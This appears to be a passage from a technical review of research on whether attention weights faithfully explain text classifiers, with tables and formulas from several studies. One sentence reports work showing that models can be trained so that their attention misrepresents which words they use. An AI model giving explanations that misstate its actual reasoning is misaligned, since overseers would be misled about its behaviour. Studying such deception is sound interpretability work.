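In one negative film review, the network put a high weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave essentially the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

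For hospital records that the network classified as diabetic, however, changing the attention weights often did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very strong evidence for diabetes, so the prediction depends on giving them enough weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to this second test. The search chose new weights separately for each text, instead of using weights produced by a trained attention layer. For an average IMDB review of 179 tokens, it could adjust 179 weights to keep one output number steady. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

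They set a harder test by training a complete new network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention:

> loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured the resulting distance on a scale from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. On IMDB, one such network had an average distance of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Even a trained layer can therefore produce very different attention that supports the same predictions. However, they found that this happens much less easily than it had appeared from the search for each text.

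The result may not extend to other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that, on question answering and natural language inference, the same training method failed to produce different attention.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that someone can train a model so that its attention misrepresents which words it uses.

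### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention weights show which vectors matter to the layer above, whatever words those vectors represent. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their networks sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

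One type of network first turned each sentence into a vector and then applied attention to the sentences. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removing the highest-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the network's label. When only one removal changed the label, it was usually that of the highest-weighted sentence. The many unchanged labels don't prove that the weights were wrong, because texts often repeat their evidence.

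Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the label changed. A good ranking should put the decisive vectors first, so that only a few removals are necessary. They compared four orders:

- random order
- highest attention weight first
- highest gradient first, where the gradient measures how the predicted label's probability responds to a small change in the weight
- highest product of weight and gradient first

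Removals in order of attention often changed the label sooner than removals in random order, but ordering by gradient usually worked better. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

The type of encoder strongly affected how many attention weights could be removed before the label changed. With a recurrent encoder, which can carry information across the whole text, the label often stayed the same until most of the weights had been removed. It changed sooner with a convolutional encoder, which combined each word only with the two nearest words on each side. With no encoder it changed much sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

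These results are strong evidence for the mixing problem, because the datasets and the attention formula stayed the same while the encoder changed. Repeated evidence in a text can explain why the label stays the same after many removals, but it can't easily explain why results on the same texts differ so much with another encoder.

Removing the encoder makes attention easier to interpret but lowers accuracy. Networks with a single attention layer were 3.2 to 6.4 points less accurate without an encoder than with the recurrent one.

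### Whether the weights contain useful information

Wiegreffe and Pinter also looked for evidence in favour of attention. They first replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, reasoning that attention can't explain much if the classifier works equally well without it. F1 fell by only 0.004 and 0.008 on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets from their later experiments.

They then trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the networks produced similar attention. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between networks, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace could change them so much. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found unstable attention, especially on the diabetes records. A developer who retrains a classifier on the same data might therefore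 get different highlights for the same text.

Their most informative test used a simple network that processes each word separately. They gave it fixed attention weights from another source during training and testing. If the LSTM's weights fall on words that are useful by themselves, those weights should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores, with the LSTM's own results first.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
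|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | .775 | .938 | .831 | .902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | .706 | .899 | .822 | .879 |
| Separate words, uniform weights | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| Separate words, own learned weights | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
| Separate words, weights from the LSTM | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| Separate words, weights from the imitating network | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

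The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, on all four datasets. The LSTM's attention therefore wasn't arbitrary, and much of it must have fallen on informative words. But the LSTM reads the whole text before computing its weights, so the weights can also reflect some of what the LSTM learned from the context.

In the last row, the imitating network classified IMDB reviews as well as the original LSTM, but its weights were worse than uniform ones for the network that reads words separately. Its LSTM had probably moved enough information to other positions for almost any weights to work. Ordinary training tends to put weight on useful words, but the architecture doesn't require it.

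The exception is anemia, where the imitating network's weights worked as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to a few highly predictive words in the records, which make it hard to find good weights that focus on other words.

#### How much rests on LSTMs

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only LSTMs, and Jain and Wallace based their main conclusions on LSTMs. Serrano and Smith's recurrent encoder was a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. None of the three papers tested attention over a pretrained transformer such as BERT, so their results don't show how well attention works there.

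Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, put the same attention layers on five encoders, including BERT. They deleted the word with the highest attention weight and measured how often the predicted label changed, averaged over five datasets.

| Encoder | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% |
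| LSTM | 6.2% |
| GRU | 6.2% |
| Separate words | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | 9.3% |

BERT did worst, which suggests the problem applies at least as much to pretrained encoders. But some classifiers' predictions are harder to change than others, and BERT may have done worst because it was more confident in its predictions.

### Plausible attention that misses the decisive word

Attention can also look sensible to people while ranking the decisive word badly. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, used an LSTM to classify how one person or thing in a sentence relates to another. They trained its attention on words that people had marked, then tested plausibility and faithfulness separately.

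On MPQA, a collection of texts with marked opinions, crowd workers preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and ordinary attention in 18.0%, with no preference in the rest. To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn to find the one that lowered the classifier's confidence most when masked. The trained attention ranked that word about 17th on average. The words ranked above it held 69% of the attention weight, compared with an expected 50% for a random ranking.

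This failure occurred even though the attention had trained on marked words. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the markings were too long and included words the classifier didn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over".

The same training worked on GFBF, a collection of sentences about whether one thing helps or harms another, where the markings averaged fewer than two words. The table gives results for sentences that the classifier labelled correctly.

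| Training on GFBF | Words to check | Weight above the decisive word |
|---|---|---|
| No marked words | 8.46 | 78% |
| 100 marked examples | 2.06 | 12% |
| All marked examples | 2.02 | 10% |

Without marked words, attention did worse than a random ranking. In the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", untrained attention focused on "Medicare" and trained attention focused on "hurt".

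The focus on "Medicare" is an especially clear sign of mixing. The researchers had replaced the two things under discussion with placeholders, so the classifier never received the word "Medicare". Any evidence of harm at that position must have come from the surrounding words, so highlighting "Medicare" would credit the prediction to the wrong word.

### Weighting attention by vector size

Several researchers have tried to correct attention scores instead of abandoning them. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, started from the fact that an attention head transforms each vector before weighting it. If xⱼ is the vector that enters the head at token *j*, and f is the head's transformation, the output at token *i* is

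> yᵢ = αᵢ₁f(x₁) + αᵢ₂f(x₂) + … + αᵢₙf(xₙ)

A high weight contributes little if the transformed vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore score a token by the length of its whole contribution:

> score = αᵢⱼ × length of f(xⱼ)

If one token has a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, its score is 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 scores 0.40, five times as much.

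This changes how to interpret BERT's large attention weights on [SEP]. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found a correlation of −0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector. A head that puts a lot of weight on [SEP] therefore tends to take little information from it. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25). BERT also gave common words shorter vectors, although their attention weights were no lower.

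Kobayashi and colleagues measured the gain in translation. They used attention in a transformer to match German words to their English translations, then compared the matches with human ones. In the best layer, using vector lengths cut the error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% when they matched German words to the English word the system was producing, and from 29.8% to 25.0% when they used the English word it had just received as input.

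They didn't test rationales or a fine-tuned classifier. The correction also works within one layer, so it can't undo mixing in earlier layers. If the vector at "painfully" mostly contains information from "unfunny", a high score for that vector would still go to "painfully".

### Tracing attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the mixing back to the original words. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and then multiplies the resulting tables of weights:

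> A = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × I
>
> rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Here L is the number of layers and I is the identity matrix, in which each token attends only to itself. The identity matrix accounts for a token keeping part of its earlier vector, since a transformer adds each layer's output to that layer's input.

The calculation for "painfully unfunny" is a small rollout, which *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes as multiplying the weights along every path and adding up the paths. The shares of 30% and 70%, and of 20% and 80%, serve as one layer's weights, and 0.9 and 0.1 are the next layer's. "Unfunny" reaches the pooled vector by two paths, worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, for a total of 0.71.

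The second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most information that could flow from each word to the output. It is much slower than rollout on long texts because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

Abnar and Zuidema first tested a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, it should rely on "key". They also tested DistilBERT on sentiment. The table gives the rank correlation between the last layer's scores and other measures of importance.

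| Model and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, word removal | .29 | .71 | .70 |
| Verb model, gradients | .46 | .54 | .61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | .09 | .13 | .14 |

In the verb model, the correlation between raw attention and word removal fell from .69 in the first layer, where little mixing has happened, to −.11 by the third. This decline fits the idea that attention weights become harder to interpret as the vectors mix.

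The improvement on DistilBERT is tiny and comes from only 100 sentences, which is a weak basis for using rollout to explain a sentiment classifier, even though rollout worked well on the verb model. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also points out that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention and didn't use a benchmark whose importance labels were independent of the model.

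Rollout also makes the strong assumption that a token's earlier vector contributes exactly half of the total in every layer, and it ignores the vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution for similar reasons.

### A learned score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras changed the classifier instead. Their method, task-scaling, multiplies each weighted vector by a score s that depends only on the word, not on its context:

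> c = α₁s₁h₁ + α₂s₂h₂ + … + αₙsₙhₙ

Each word has a value, s, that is meant to give the pooled vector some information that clearly belongs to a single word. The word "dull" has the same s in every review. In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each word in the vocabulary and multiplies it by the sum of the numbers in the word's input vector.

They tested the method by deleting words from the top of a ranking until the label changed. The table gives the average share of the text they had to delete, so lower is better. "Before" refers to the ordinary classifier and "after" to the simplest version of task-scaling.

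| Encoder | Attention: before | After | Attention × gradient: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .59 | .46 | .52 | .29 |
| LSTM | .56 | .48 | .44 | .20 |
| Convolutional | .45 | .47 | .27 | .16 |
| Separate words | .41 | .43 | .17 | .15 |

Task-scaling helped most with encoders that mix information across the whole text. With the attention × gradient ranking, the share for BERT fell by almost half. In hospital records, the average over all encoders fell from about 220 words to 44. BERT's F1 dropped by no more than two points on any dataset.

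The gain for plain attention weights is smaller and less consistent. When Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted only the top-weighted word, task-scaling raised the share of changed labels from 4.8% to 6.2% for BERT but lowered it for the other four encoders, including a drop from 6.2% to 4.8% for the LSTM.

A likely reason is that α is no longer the full weight. A word with α = 0.5 and s = 0.1 has less influence on the pooled vector than one with α = 0.2 and s = 2, assuming their vectors are similar. Ranking by α ignores s, while the gradient accounts for it. The attention × gradient scores are therefore the better choice for extracting rationales with task-scaling. The vectors hᵢ are still contextual, so the method reduces the mixing problem but does not remove it.

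### What attention leaves out even without mixing

Attention weights would be incomplete explanations even if every vector described only one word. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) showed this mathematically for a transformer with a single attention layer. Each vector entering that layer depends only on one word and its position, so it contains no information from other words.

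With one attention head, let oₜ be the score that the output layer would give to word *t*'s vector alone. A positive oₜ supports the positive label and a negative one counts against it. The classifier's output is

> f = α₁o₁ + α₂o₂ + … + αₙoₙ

The attention weight is only half of each term, and a highlight based on attention leaves out the other half.

The gradient for word *t* includes both:

> gradientₜ = αₜ × [A + (oₜ − f) × B]

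A describes how changing the word's input vector would affect the output if the attention weights stayed fixed. B describes how the change would affect the word's own raw attention score. Because αₜ multiplies both terms, gradients and attention should agree to some extent, which may explain part of the correlation Jain and Wallace measured.

Lopardo and colleagues also studied LIME, with a placeholder standing in for each removed word. For long texts in which no word repeats, they proved that LIME's score is approximately

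> LIMEₜ = 1.5 × (αₜoₜ − αₜ′oₜ′)

The marked symbols are the values for the placeholder in the same position. LIME therefore measures what the word contributes beyond what the placeholder would.

Suppose "popular" has an attention weight of 0.4 and an output score of 0, "questionable" has a weight of 0.3 and an output score of −2, and the placeholder's output score is 0. Attention ranks "popular" first. LIME correctly shows that "popular" had no effect, with a score of 0, and that "questionable" counted against the positive label, with a score of 1.5 × 0.3 × (−2) = −0.9.

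Lopardo and colleagues show the same pattern in a real review. Attention ranked "popular" highest, while LIME and all the gradient methods ranked "questionable" highest. Only LIME and input × gradient showed that "questionable" was negative.

Weighting attention by vector length wouldn't fully solve this, because a long vector can still have an output score of 0. The formulas don't apply directly to BERT, which has many layers and non-linear steps between them. Lopardo and colleagues warn that even the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

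### Current language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original dispute relied largely on encoder models that classify text. Later work on models that generate text has not refuted the main objections. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, repeats the point that different attention weights can produce nearly identical predictions. Lopardo and colleagues cite a theoretical study of transformers that process nested brackets, which found that one layer's attention could be almost random without much loss of accuracy.

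These objections don't justify rejecting attention altogether. Huang and Chan describe raw attention as efficient but not always faithful, and note that adding gradients improves it. Once Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, had learned how much to rely on each attention head, it did about as well as methods that repeatedly remove text.

Researchers have also started using attention for narrower purposes than explaining a whole prediction. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes FlowTracer, which treats the attention weights in a reasoning model as a network of links between tokens and keeps the routes that lead to the answer. Developers can use these routes to decide which tokens get credit during training. The paper describes raw attention as a mixture of useful structure and noise, and doesn't claim that attention fully explains the model's reasoning. According to the paper, there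 will probably be more noise in very long texts, and FlowTracer currently works only when the answer's location in the output is known.
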